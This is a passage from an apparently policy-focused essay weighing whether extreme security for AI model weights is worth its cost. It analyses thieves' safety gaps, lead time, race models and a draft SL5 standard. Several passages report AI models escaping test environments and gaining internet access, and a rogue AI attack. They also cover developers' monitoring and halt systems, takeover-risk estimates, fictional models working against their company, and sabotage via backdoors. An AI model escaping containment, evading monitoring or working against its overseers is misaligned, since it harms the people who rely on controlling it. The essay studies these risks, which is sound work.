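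OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. It also introduced monitoring that takes about 20% extra computing power, according to The Next Web. Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

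The repeated escapes suggest that the leading developers did not have their models under reliable control, but the pauses, and the willingness to give up a fifth of the computing power, suggest that at least one developer will make real sacrifices to improve. OpenAI and two independent research firms also published their findings about the July incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A secret programme could hide the same accident from everyone, including outside researchers who might have explained what went wrong.

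Counting incidents is a poor way to compare the safety of developers and thieves, because companies that investigate and disclose their failures will appear to have more of them. The absence of a known containment failure at a Chinese military laboratory is almost no evidence that the laboratory is safe, because we would not expect to hear of one.

The incidents are still a good reason to raise one's estimate of the developer's risk, which narrows the gap unless the same evidence also raises the estimate for the thief. In the invented example, the developer's risk after a theft was 12% and the reckless thief's was 30%. If the developer's risk were 20% instead, the gap would shrink from 18 percentage points to 10. With replaced risk, extreme security breaks even at a 10-point gap, assuming that pressure from the theft still adds two points to the developer's risk.

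Alexander argues more broadly that the large companies do not have things under control either, because "nobody knows how to align AI", meaning that nobody can yet ensure that a model has the aims its makers want. If a catastrophe comes from a model's own aims, a careful company could suffer it almost as easily as a careless thief running the same weights.

Even with alignment unsolved, some holders are still more dangerous than others. Isolation, monitoring and a willingness to stop can all reduce the harm a badly aligned model does, and organisations differ in all three. The July incident ended because Hugging Face was watching its systems. Alexander's point therefore narrows the gap much more for people who think such controls will fail against a sufficiently capable AI than for people who think they will provide useful time.

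### Smaller states

Most of the evidence on smaller states is about how they regulate companies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. It scores them on six dimensions with 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical safety, evaluation and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling how people deploy AI, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

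A government with few people able to evaluate a frontier model would probably struggle to run a stolen one safely. Most smaller states have never trained such a model, so their staff would have little experience of how one fails. This makes a positive gap likely. But the assessment is only weak evidence of what a state agency would do with stolen weights, because it leaves out military AI, and a country without an incident-reporting system for companies could still have a disciplined intelligence service.

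Limited computing power would restrict some of the damage a small state could do, as with criminal groups. The state might use a stolen model for hacking or intelligence analysis but never have enough chips to automate AI research with it. Its lack of precautions would then matter less for the most extreme outcomes, though a buyer or ally with more chips could change that.

### China, Russia and their secret programmes

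If China stole an American model, the weights might go to a company such as Z.ai or DeepSeek, a civilian state laboratory, or a military or intelligence unit. The evidence on Chinese companies applies directly only to the first case. It suggests a moderate safety gap if the victim is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and perhaps none if the victim is a developer with weaker practices. But the theft that SL5 is mainly meant to prevent would be one of the Chinese government's highest priorities, and there is no particular reason to expect the government to give the weights to a company to run as an ordinary product.

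Almost nothing is public about how Chinese military or intelligence units test, monitor or contain AI models. The available material covers whether they use AI and for what. A report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, says that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and delays have so far prevented wide deployment (Chinese translation in Huxiu, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, 2026). Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

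Governments may know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese AI (2026) has a classified annex, and another annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations of military ties.

The same uncertainty exists on the American side. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic's chief executive was asked about the company's possible role in a US strike during the campaign against Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used its system. If a developer can't say how its own government uses its model in an operation, outsiders can say even less about how a foreign government uses a stolen one.

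We have no direct evidence, so we can only reason from what secret programmes are like. They usually have isolated networks, vetted staff and no customers, and their governments have reason to fear losing control of the model. These features would make accidents less likely. A model that escaped its test environment there would have a harder time reaching the internet than OpenAI's models did in July.

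Other features of a state programme tend to make it less safe. Secrecy keeps out independent testers, makes it harder for staff to warn anyone outside their chain of command, and prevents the programme from learning openly from its mistakes. A military unit may also be in a hurry, and it may connect the model to weapons or hacking tools that make any failure more serious. A state could borrow experienced staff from its AI companies, but they would bring some of those companies' habits, good and bad.

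These considerations don't settle whether the gap is positive or negative. Someone with no idea how careful a Chinese state programme would be might give equal weight to the three thieves in the invented example, whose risks were 5%, 12% and 30%. The average risk is about 16%, so the expected gap is a modest four percentage points or so. Extreme security then has a net benefit of 0.049 with added risk and −0.013 with replaced risk. The expected gap is positive because a reckless thief can exceed the developer's risk by much more than a careful thief can fall below it.

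The result depends on how likely each kind of thief is. To reach the ten-point gap that replaced risk requires, someone would have to think the thief is more likely than not to be reckless, even if the only alternative were a thief exactly as careful as the developer. The commercial evidence gives little support for thinking this about a state programme, but also little reason to rule it out.

None of the company grades or model tests described above includes a Russian developer, so even the indirect evidence available for China is missing for Russia.

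### The likely gap for each thief

The estimates below use the scale of the invented example, in which the developer's risk after a theft is 12%. A small gap is under five percentage points, a moderate one is five to fifteen, and a large one is over fifteen. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above. They leave out deliberate attacks and the disadvantage every thief starts with because some safeguards stay behind.

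| Thief | Likely size of the gap | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists | Large if they can run the model at scale or spread it widely, otherwise small or even negative | Good reasons to expect poor precautions, but almost no direct evidence on the risk of an accidental catastrophe |
| Smaller states | Probably small to moderate | Weakly, from a survey of civilian regulation and from their lack of experience |
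| A rival company with similar practices | Close to zero, in either direction | Moderately, from company grades and the 2026 incidents |
| A company with weaker practices, Western or Chinese | Moderate if it steals from a leading developer, small or negative if it steals from a weak one | Moderately for policies and safeguards against customers, weakly for catastrophe |
| China, if a leading Chinese company runs the model | Small to moderate for a theft from a leading American developer | Moderately for policies and safeguards, weakly for catastrophe |
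| China, if a military or intelligence programme runs the model | Unknown, and possibly negative | Hardly at all, because almost nothing about such programmes' precautions is public |
| Russia | Unknown | Hardly at all, with no comparable evidence even on its companies |

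## Reasons to prevent theft even by a careful thief

The safety gap is hardest to estimate for the state programmes that SL5 is meant to stop, so the case for extreme security would be stronger if it did not depend on the gap. Three arguments for preventing theft apply even to a careful thief. A careful thief here means one as careful as the developer would be in the same position, so it may still hurry when the developer hurries. First, theft shortens the developer's lead and leaves less time for safety work. Second, it adds another organisation that might make a mistake. Third, the thief might deliberately use the model against others.

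### How theft shortens a lead

AI safety researchers have discussed a numerical example of the first argument. A leading developer has an AI that can do about 90% of AI research. At full speed, the developer would need four months to train a much better AI and another four to train one that is roughly superintelligent. Its rival has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take the rival about 20 months with a stolen copy. Without a copy, the rival would first need about 18 months to build an equally good model.

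On these estimates, the leader wins easily even after a theft, because it needs 8 months and the thief needs 40. But the leader knows little about its rival and thinks each of the rival's steps could take from 5 to 80 months. It also thinks the rival might build its own equivalent model in as little as 12 months. A leader that is terrified of losing will plan for the shortest time in both cases.

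| Months, on the leader's cautious estimates | No theft | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rival builds an equal model | 12 | 0 |
| Rival takes its next step | 5 | 5 |
| Time the leader can count on | 17 | 5 |
| Time the leader needs at full speed | 8 | 8 |

With 17 months, the leader could give half its computing power to safety, which would stretch its two steps to about 16 months, and still expect to finish first. It would also have an extra year to negotiate with the rival and develop ways to check that both sides kept their promises. With 5 months, it can't count on winning even at full speed, so it will be under great pressure not to slow down.

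The example slightly overstates the harm of theft because it counts only one of the rival's two steps. Counting both gives the leader 22 months without a theft and 10 months with one, which leaves two months to spare. Theft still shortens the leader's time by a year, which is how long the rival would have needed to build the model itself. A rival only six months behind would save about six months, so the lead-time argument is strongest for a developer that is far ahead.

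The leader also has to know about the theft, or at least suspect it, before it feels pressure to speed up. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which theft of weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in every game. The thieves often kept it quiet, and the victims found out near the end that their lead might be worthless. A developer that does not know about a theft carries on at its careful pace. The thief may then overtake it, but if the thief is equally careful, that alone does not make a catastrophe more likely. A theft that the developer discovers may therefore damage safety more than one it never notices.

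A second scenario from the same discussion concerns timing. For commercial reasons, a company builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, and China steals it immediately because the company's security is weak. The US government then imposes extreme security on the company, which protects later models from theft. But China's research is now much faster, so the United States races to build AI far beyond human ability in order to stay ahead. If governments will eventually impose extreme security anyway, it should be ready before the first model worth stealing.

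Being unprepared could have one advantage, since a company that had to install extreme security in a hurry might need to pause its other work. But that pause would probably come before AI could help much with safety research, when a pause is less valuable.

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote on the blog AI Lab Watch that companies' published plans to reach only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI were "very inadequate". He argued that if a rival can immediately steal AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer cannot put safety first without being overtaken. He had in mind AI that is as useful to a company as making its employees ten times faster. That would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because research also depends on computing power.

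Stein-Perlman's argument depends on the theft happening quickly. If SL4 held off a determined state for a year or two, the developer would keep most of its lead during the period that matters, and SL5 would add less.

### How much lead a developer needs

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, connects lead time to the chance that AI systems take over. Ryan Greenblatt describes five plans in order of how much political support they need:

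- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside the company does what it can with little support and limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

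Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post, gives the estimate for Plan D as about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world.

Theft threatens Plan C most directly, because a single successful operation could wipe out a lead of a few months. Plan B depends on keeping secrets safe for years. But we can't infer from these estimates how much risk a month of lead removes, because plans with more time also have more willing leaders and governments, and a developer under Plan D might have a long lead and waste it.

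*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a 2026 roadmap for Plan C, explains when the company should use its lead, assumed to be 1 to 12 months. By default, the company keeps improving its AI until it can take over both AI research and safety research. It stops only then because more capable AI can do more useful safety work per month. The company then uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy, and keeps a little in reserve so the AI can also proceed carefully once it is in charge.

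A theft just before the planned pause would do the most harm, since the company would have saved its lead for that moment. The roadmap says that even if nothing goes wrong, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. A lead of a few months improves the odds but does not make the situation safe.

### A fictional theft

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, describes such a theft. In mid-2026 in the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain, which protects its weights at about SL3. Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security after a theft, so it waits for a better model. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

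OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, although a chip shortage limits it to half of OpenBrain's pace. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it. The main objection is that DeepCent is "just two months behind".

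The story then splits into two endings. In the first, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity loses control. In the second, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, switches to a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its entire lead by December. It recovers because the government has merged the computing power of the leading American companies, which gives OpenBrain a fivefold advantage in chips over DeepCent.

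The lead is two months in both endings, so its length does not determine the outcome. A short lead makes caution riskier, and people then decide whether to accept the risk. A slightly longer lead doesn't help either. In the first ending, DeepCent falls to three months behind and China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?"

In the second ending, DeepCent is also under pressure. It suspects that its own model is untrustworthy but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work. A thief that starts out careful could become reckless in the same way, so part of any safety gap that appears after a theft may be caused by the race the theft started.

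Another scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes much the same theft, and China is more than six months behind before it happens. Both stories are useful mainly because writing a scenario requires spelling out who decides what, and when. Neither is evidence about how likely theft is or how governments would respond.

### Whether the developer would spend its lead on safety

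The lead-time argument applies even if the thief is as careful as the developer, but it assumes that the developer will use a longer lead to work on safety. If the developer would instead use the extra months to build more powerful AI, protecting its lead does little for safety and may only make the danger arrive sooner.

In the simple model, with replaced risk and a thief as careful as the developer, extreme security broke even only if theft raised the developer's own risk from 10% to 16%. Gan assumed that a year of safety research lowers the danger by about 40%, so that rise corresponds to losing about eleven months of safety work. If a theft took away a 12-month lead, the security would be worthwhile only if the developer had planned to spend almost all of that year on safety. If it had planned to spend only three months on safety, its risk would rise to about 11%, which is far too little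 to justify the security. The inputs are invented, but the figures show that the value of preventing theft depends on how much of the lead the developer would spend on safety, as well as on the length of the lead.

There is little evidence that developers would use a long lead well. The Plan C roadmap assumes a company willing to slow down for several months, but it predicts that companies will do something much less reasonable in practice. OpenAI's second pause in 2026 lasted eleven days, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a race but far less than the nine or more months that the example above would allow.

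Governments have not always used a lead to slow down either. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and its lead had become enormous by the time it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former US military analyst, who pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after that.

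*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what they would do with a lead of about a year. They could try to cripple the rival's AI programme with hacking or air strikes, share the technology to buy the rival off, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until the rival catches up. The essay doubts that governments would choose the drastic options, and dismisses the idea of asking the AI for a plan. Someone who favours extreme security for the sake of safety has a better answer than most, which is to spend the year on safety research and negotiating a treaty. But they still need a reason to think the people in charge would choose it.

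Supporters of the argument recognise this problem. Some of them want developers to tell the public about major advances almost as they happen, because they fear that a company working in secret would use its lead to seize power. They think developers should secure the weights and also be more open about what they are doing with them.

### The case that theft could calm a race

Other AI safety researchers are not sure whether better security makes a race more dangerous or less. In one of their arguments, two rivals are level, but neither can see the other's models and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each will invest more just in case, then notice the other's investment and invest more again. If they could steal each other's models, they would both know that they were level. Counting a rival's nuclear weapons can calm an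 arms race for the same reason.

Their other argument is that good security may encourage both sides to race. A lead is worth more to the winner if a rival can't steal it, and losing is more frightening to a country that can't copy the winner's model. The forum post on racing mentioned earlier describes this only as a possible side effect of security and doesn't claim that it outweighs the benefits.

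The Plan C roadmap argues that if China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and research, China slows down whenever the United States does. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls an early slowdown in that case "basically free", because American companies could slow to the speed China would manage by itself without losing anything. This works only if American companies coordinate and Chinese research is slow without leaks. It also fails once the thief has a model good enough to do AI research, because the thief can then advance even if the leader stops.

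Researchers who favour security have replied to both main arguments. On the argument about knowledge, they point out that a rival could learn how good a model is without a copy, for instance by using it through a restricted online service. It is difficult to prove that the service runs the developer's best model and that the developer has not weakened it for visitors. Good enough checks may still be possible with a lot of work, and spies may provide some of the information anyway.

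The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan published as a story, goes much further. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about the plan, explains that each country could see all of the other's AI research, including code, designs and results, and run its own experiments. Nobody could copy the weights, and even the researchers could not access them directly. The post admits that companies would lose most of their trade secrets and the United States much of its lead. The proposal is demanding, but it shows that a country could see a rival's work without being able to steal its weights. Someone convinced by the argument from knowledge could therefore support both extreme security and much more openness.

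Three differences also weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons. A spy who copies a model can use it, whereas an inspector who counts warheads doesn't acquire any. Unlike a warhead, a stolen model can help to build a better one. And a country with several thousand warheads gains little from another thousand, but a country that stole a powerful model and chose not to develop it further could fall far behind a rival that continued development.

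One reply to the argument that theft reduces the prize for developing AI is that companies develop it mainly to make money, and the possibility of theft has not deterred them. No developer has security that could stop a top-priority state operation, yet the leading ones are spending heavily and moving fast. The prize could matter more to a government deciding whether to begin a crash programme, which would care more about its position relative to rivals than about sales.

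### What happens when rivals know more

Armstrong and colleagues study the argument from knowledge using the race model described earlier, in which the team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins and its safety level determines the chance of disaster. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's ability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Each team's ability is a random number between zero and an upper limit. When the limit is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

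The table applies their formulas to two teams. Enmity again measures how much each team minds losing.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any abilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, ability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, ability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it is the least realistic case and spying can't create it, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. It is safer for each team to know only its own ability when the rivals are bitter and skill matters a lot, but openness is safer when the rivals are milder and the race rewards cutting corners. This is because a team that knows only its own ability takes large risks when it thinks it is weak, while a team that knows everything takes large risks when its rival is close behind.

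Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise one assumption in this model, that the better-performing team always wins. They allow for luck. If k1 and k2 are the two sides' performance levels, the first side wins with probability

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At an m of zero the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. In the main case they plot, which has high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At an m of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. So the earlier result, that openness is dangerous between bitter rivals, holds only if small leads count for a great deal.

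The Cold War suggests that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with 40 American missiles. Better information might have prevented the early rush, but the American total passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the United States knew of the mistake. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and the United States gave its own delayed programme new priority.

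Which case fits AI depends on the stage of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. SL5 matters most when AI is about to automate AI research, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think that even a few months' lead would then be decisive. If they are right, knowing that a rival is close is most dangerous at that point. If they overestimate how predictable progress is, they may cut corners needlessly.

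Neither model includes theft, which changes the two sides' relative capabilities as well as what they know. In these models, openness helps when it reveals that one side is far ahead, because the weaker side then gives up or the stronger one relaxes. Theft narrows that gap. If both sides know about the theft, they become rivals who know they are nearly level, which is the most dangerous position in either model. If the theft is secret, only the thief has learned anything, and neither model covers that case.

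The argument about the prize also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity when every team knows all the teams' abilities. Easy theft shrinks the lead, but it may also reduce enmity, since losing matters less to a team that can copy the winner. If the prospect of theft halved both, the leader would be as careful as before. If theft halved a lead of 0.5 but lowered enmity only from 1 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 69%. If theft closed the lead completely, the leader would take no precautions, however mild the rivalry. In practice, a thief with fewer chips would still be somewhat behind, so theft would rarely close the lead completely.

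In Stafford and colleagues' model, discussed earlier, danger can fall when a laggard catches up with a very hostile leader, which gives the sceptics some formal support. But *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. The two sides can sometimes keep this bargain without outside enforcement, though if winning is very valuable, whether they can depends on the size of the gap between them. A leader whose discoveries have already been stolen has less to offer, so even someone who wants the technology to be shared eventually has a reason to prevent theft.

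### Another holder who can make mistakes

The second argument is that theft gives one more organisation the chance to have an accident. Under the added-risk assumption, this alone makes theft harmful, even without a race and even if the thief is as careful as the developer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If several careful organisations hold the same system, the most optimistic one determines whether it is used, although they may all have the same standards. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to use. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is almost 10% with two holders and about 19% with four.

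More holders may also make each of them less careful. Each side's precautions reduce its own chance of winning but only partly determine how safe the outcome is, so each has a reason to rely on the other's, as countries do with pollution. This helps to explain why Emery-Xu and colleagues found races more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. In the simplest version of their model, where neither side knows its ability, each side's effort on safety is 45% lower when both affect safety equally than when only the winner does. This figure assumes an enmity of 0.9, the value they use elsewhere.

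Whether a second organisation adds danger depends partly on whether it can talk to the first. Two laboratories working openly on the same model might catch flaws that one would miss. A thief that found a dangerous flaw would have to choose between keeping quiet and revealing the theft. It might find a way to send an anonymous warning, particularly since, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) stresses, losing control of a superintelligent AI would harm both the developer and its rival. But the developer shouldn't count on such a warning, and it would have no way to warn a thief it didn't know about.

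The argument is also stronger when few organisations have comparable models, because adding a second holder of a uniquely dangerous model is a bigger change than adding an eleventh. A survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build general AI in 2020, but very few of them could have trained a frontier model.

### Hostile use by a careful thief

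A thief who handles a stolen model safely can still be hostile. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, sorts the main effects of AI on the balance of power into three groups. AI changes how states deter attacks and project force, what resources they have, and how well they understand and adapt to events. A state that stole a model and kept it under perfect control could gain in all three ways.

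The officials in *AI 2027* worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against hacking. The stolen Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but it can run as thousands of copies that look for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Less dramatically, the model could be used to build better software for drones and other weapons the thief already has.

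Careful handling could increase the danger of deliberate use. A commander is more likely to use a cyberweapon that has been thoroughly tested and will hit only its target than one that might spread back home. A well-run intelligence service is also better at keeping the theft secret until it wants to use what it stole. So evidence that a state programme is careful may strengthen the argument from deliberate use, even though it weakens the argument from accidents.

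Hostile use can also need much less computing power than AI research does, so a shortage of chips protects the world from only some stolen models. Automating research takes many chips for months, which is why a thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power was so slow in the example. Finding a flaw in important software, or working out how to make a weapon, might take only a few copies of the model, and the thief keeps the result even if it loses the model.

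The developer's country has the same model, though, and often more chips to run it on. It can look for flaws in its own power grid and banks before the thief does. This limits the damage where defenders can repair systems quickly, but helps much less against new weapons or where repairs take years.

Preventing theft also leaves the developer, or its government, as the only holder of the weights. In one ending of *AI 2027*, some of the executives and officials in charge of the leading AI consider using it to take over the world. Supporters of the lead-time argument concede that the world may be safer with more AI projects if such power grabs or wars of conquest are more likely than accidents, and if a small lead does not give an overwhelming advantage. In that case, a rival with its own copy could stop the developer's country from dominating everyone else.

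The argument from hostile use therefore depends on a judgement about intentions, just as the argument from accidents depends on a judgement about care. Americans may find it obvious that China would do more harm with the model than their own government would. People in a third country might fear both governments, and might prefer either that one has no rival or that the two hold each other back. In the simple model with no safety gap, the other harms of theft had to be as bad as four extra percentage points of catastrophe risk to justify extreme security. Any abuse of power by the developer's side that the theft would have prevented must be subtracted from those harms before they are compared with that threshold.

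## What extreme security prevents and what it costs

All of these reasons for preventing theft assume that extreme security would keep the thief from getting a comparable model. It might not if the thief could steal from another company or get similar abilities without theft. The example in the simple model set q, the cut in the probability of theft, at 0.5 and C, the risk that the security itself adds, at 0.03. Real security programmes could prevent much less theft than that, and nobody has measured how much risk they add.

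### When several companies have similar models

In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Holden Karnofsky gave a reason to expect a small q. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy in February 2026. He imagined ten AI companies with similarly capable models, one or three of which make their weights impossible to steal. He argued that this would do little for safety, because a state that cannot steal from one company will steal from another. Nearly all of the benefit comes when the last companies secure their models too.

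Suppose a thief has an independent 30% chance of stealing the weights from each of the ten companies. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 97%. Perfect security at three of the companies leaves seven targets and lowers that chance to about 92%. The first company to secure itself lowers the chance of a theft by about one percentage point, and the tenth lowers it by 30 points.

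Here q is about 0.05, a tenth of the value in the earlier example. If C is still 0.03, extreme security at the three companies breaks even under added risk only if the thief has a 66% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under replaced risk it never breaks even, because it is worth less than 0.02 even against a thief that would be certain to cause a catastrophe if it got ahead.

The next table applies the same formulas to other numbers of companies, with the same 30% chance of theft at each unprotected one.

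| Companies with similar models | Companies with perfect security | Chance of at least one theft | Thief's risk at break-even, added risk | Thief's risk at break-even, replaced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Falls from 30% to 0% | 9% | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | Falls from 66% to 51% | 20% | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | Falls from 97% to 92% | 66% | No thief is bad enough |
| 10 | 10 | Falls from 97% to 0% | 1% | 15% |

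The developer's own risk after a theft was 12%, so stopping a thief as careful as the developer is worthwhile only in the first and last rows, and only under added risk. Extreme security requires a larger safety gap to justify it when protection across the industry is less complete. The last row is uncertain because C would probably change if all ten companies adopted extreme security. C could be higher because every careful developer would slow down, or lower because none would fall behind the others.

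The assumption of independent chances makes securing a few companies look more useful than it is. A determined state would move its hackers and money from the protected companies to the unprotected ones, raising the 30% chance of theft at each unprotected one. But the calculation also understates the benefit by counting only the first theft. If different thieves steal from different companies, each theft puts a model in new hands, and under added risk each new holder is another danger. Perfect security at three of the ten companies lowers the expected number of thefts from 3 to 2.1, a larger proportional reduction than in the chance of at least one theft.

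Karnofsky's argument also depends on many companies having models similar enough to be equally good targets. If a few months of progress make a big difference to the thief, only the leader matters as a target, and the first row of the table applies. The case for extreme security is therefore strongest for a company that is clearly closest to automating AI research.

Protection against sabotage works differently, in Karnofsky's view, because each company that protects itself gives the world another reliable source of AI. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a model or make it secretly loyal to someone other than its owner. If attackers sabotage seven of ten companies, the world still has three reliable sources, which is much better than none. A company that can prove its models are clean can also win customers from rivals that can't. Karnofsky had long treated the theft of weights as the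 main danger, but this reasoning made him consider putting more emphasis on preventing sabotage.

He has a stake in the question because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and the argument suits a company that finds protection against theft expensive. That doesn't change whether his arithmetic is right. A better objection is that sabotage may be harder to prevent than theft. A developer can limit what leaves its network, but it has to bring in enormous amounts of training data, any of which could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to isolate and screen all outside data, but they admit that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker.

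### What a thief can get without the weights

A would-be thief can also download a model that someone else has published. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For hacking ability, the research group Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

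On these figures, stealing a model already on sale saves the thief a few months. In the invented example, extreme security breaks even against a reckless thief who would catch up anyway if it delays the thief by about five months. Three months would be too short, but six or seven would be enough. Against a thief as careful as the developer, the delay would have to be about a year, which is longer than either figure.

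Distillation, the subject of the US advisory of September 2026, is another substitute for stealing the weights. Extreme weight security does not prevent it as long as the developer sells access to the model. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, doubts that a developer could block distillation without making its product less useful. He also thinks people overrate distillation. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks.

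A state could also steal the methods behind a model and train its own. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which go out of date, a stolen method can improve every model the state trains afterwards, if it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For example, a state that had stolen the technique of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it could have made all its own models more useful.

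Methods are also much harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, so they could be stolen even if the weights were protected at SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to top-priority state operations, could readily exploit human sources and weak procedures.

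The states that only SL5 could stop are the ones best placed to use these substitutes. A criminal gang can download an open-weight model, but it can't do much with a stolen training method. China has companies that publish models close to the frontier, engineers who can apply a stolen idea, and a large but limited supply of chips. Keeping the weights safe still delays China, but the length of the delay depends on what else leaks, more so than for most thieves.

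### Why unreleased models are a better target

The figures for open-weight models probably understate what a thief would gain from the most valuable theft, that of an unreleased model, because they compare open-weight models with closed models already on sale. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If open-weight models trail closed models on sale by three months, as Raschka estimates, a thief who steals the weights six months before release gets a model nine months ahead of the best open-weight one.

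The other substitutes also work less well. An outsider cannot distil a model it cannot query, unless it first breaks into the company. Stolen methods would still help, but the thief would need time and a great many chips to train an equal model. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers approaching automated AI research to earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access, which would give them less reason to release those models.

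The same lead in months can also be a larger gap in ability at some times than at others. If a model triples the pace of AI research, as the stolen model in *AI 2027* did, three months of using it produces nine months of ordinary progress. An open-weight model three months behind could then be far less capable than the leading model.

Extreme security is therefore much easier to justify for a few unreleased research models than for all of a company's models. Protecting only those few would also cost less, because the company doesn't have to serve them to millions of customers.

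### What the draft standard demands

Thiergart and colleagues have published the most detailed account of what SL5 would involve, although their first draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. Their task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The main requirements are:

- The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", even more isolated parts of that network, each inside a single building.
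- Chips in an enclave run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can write code there and try it out on the spot.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.
- Staff work in shielded rooms without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.
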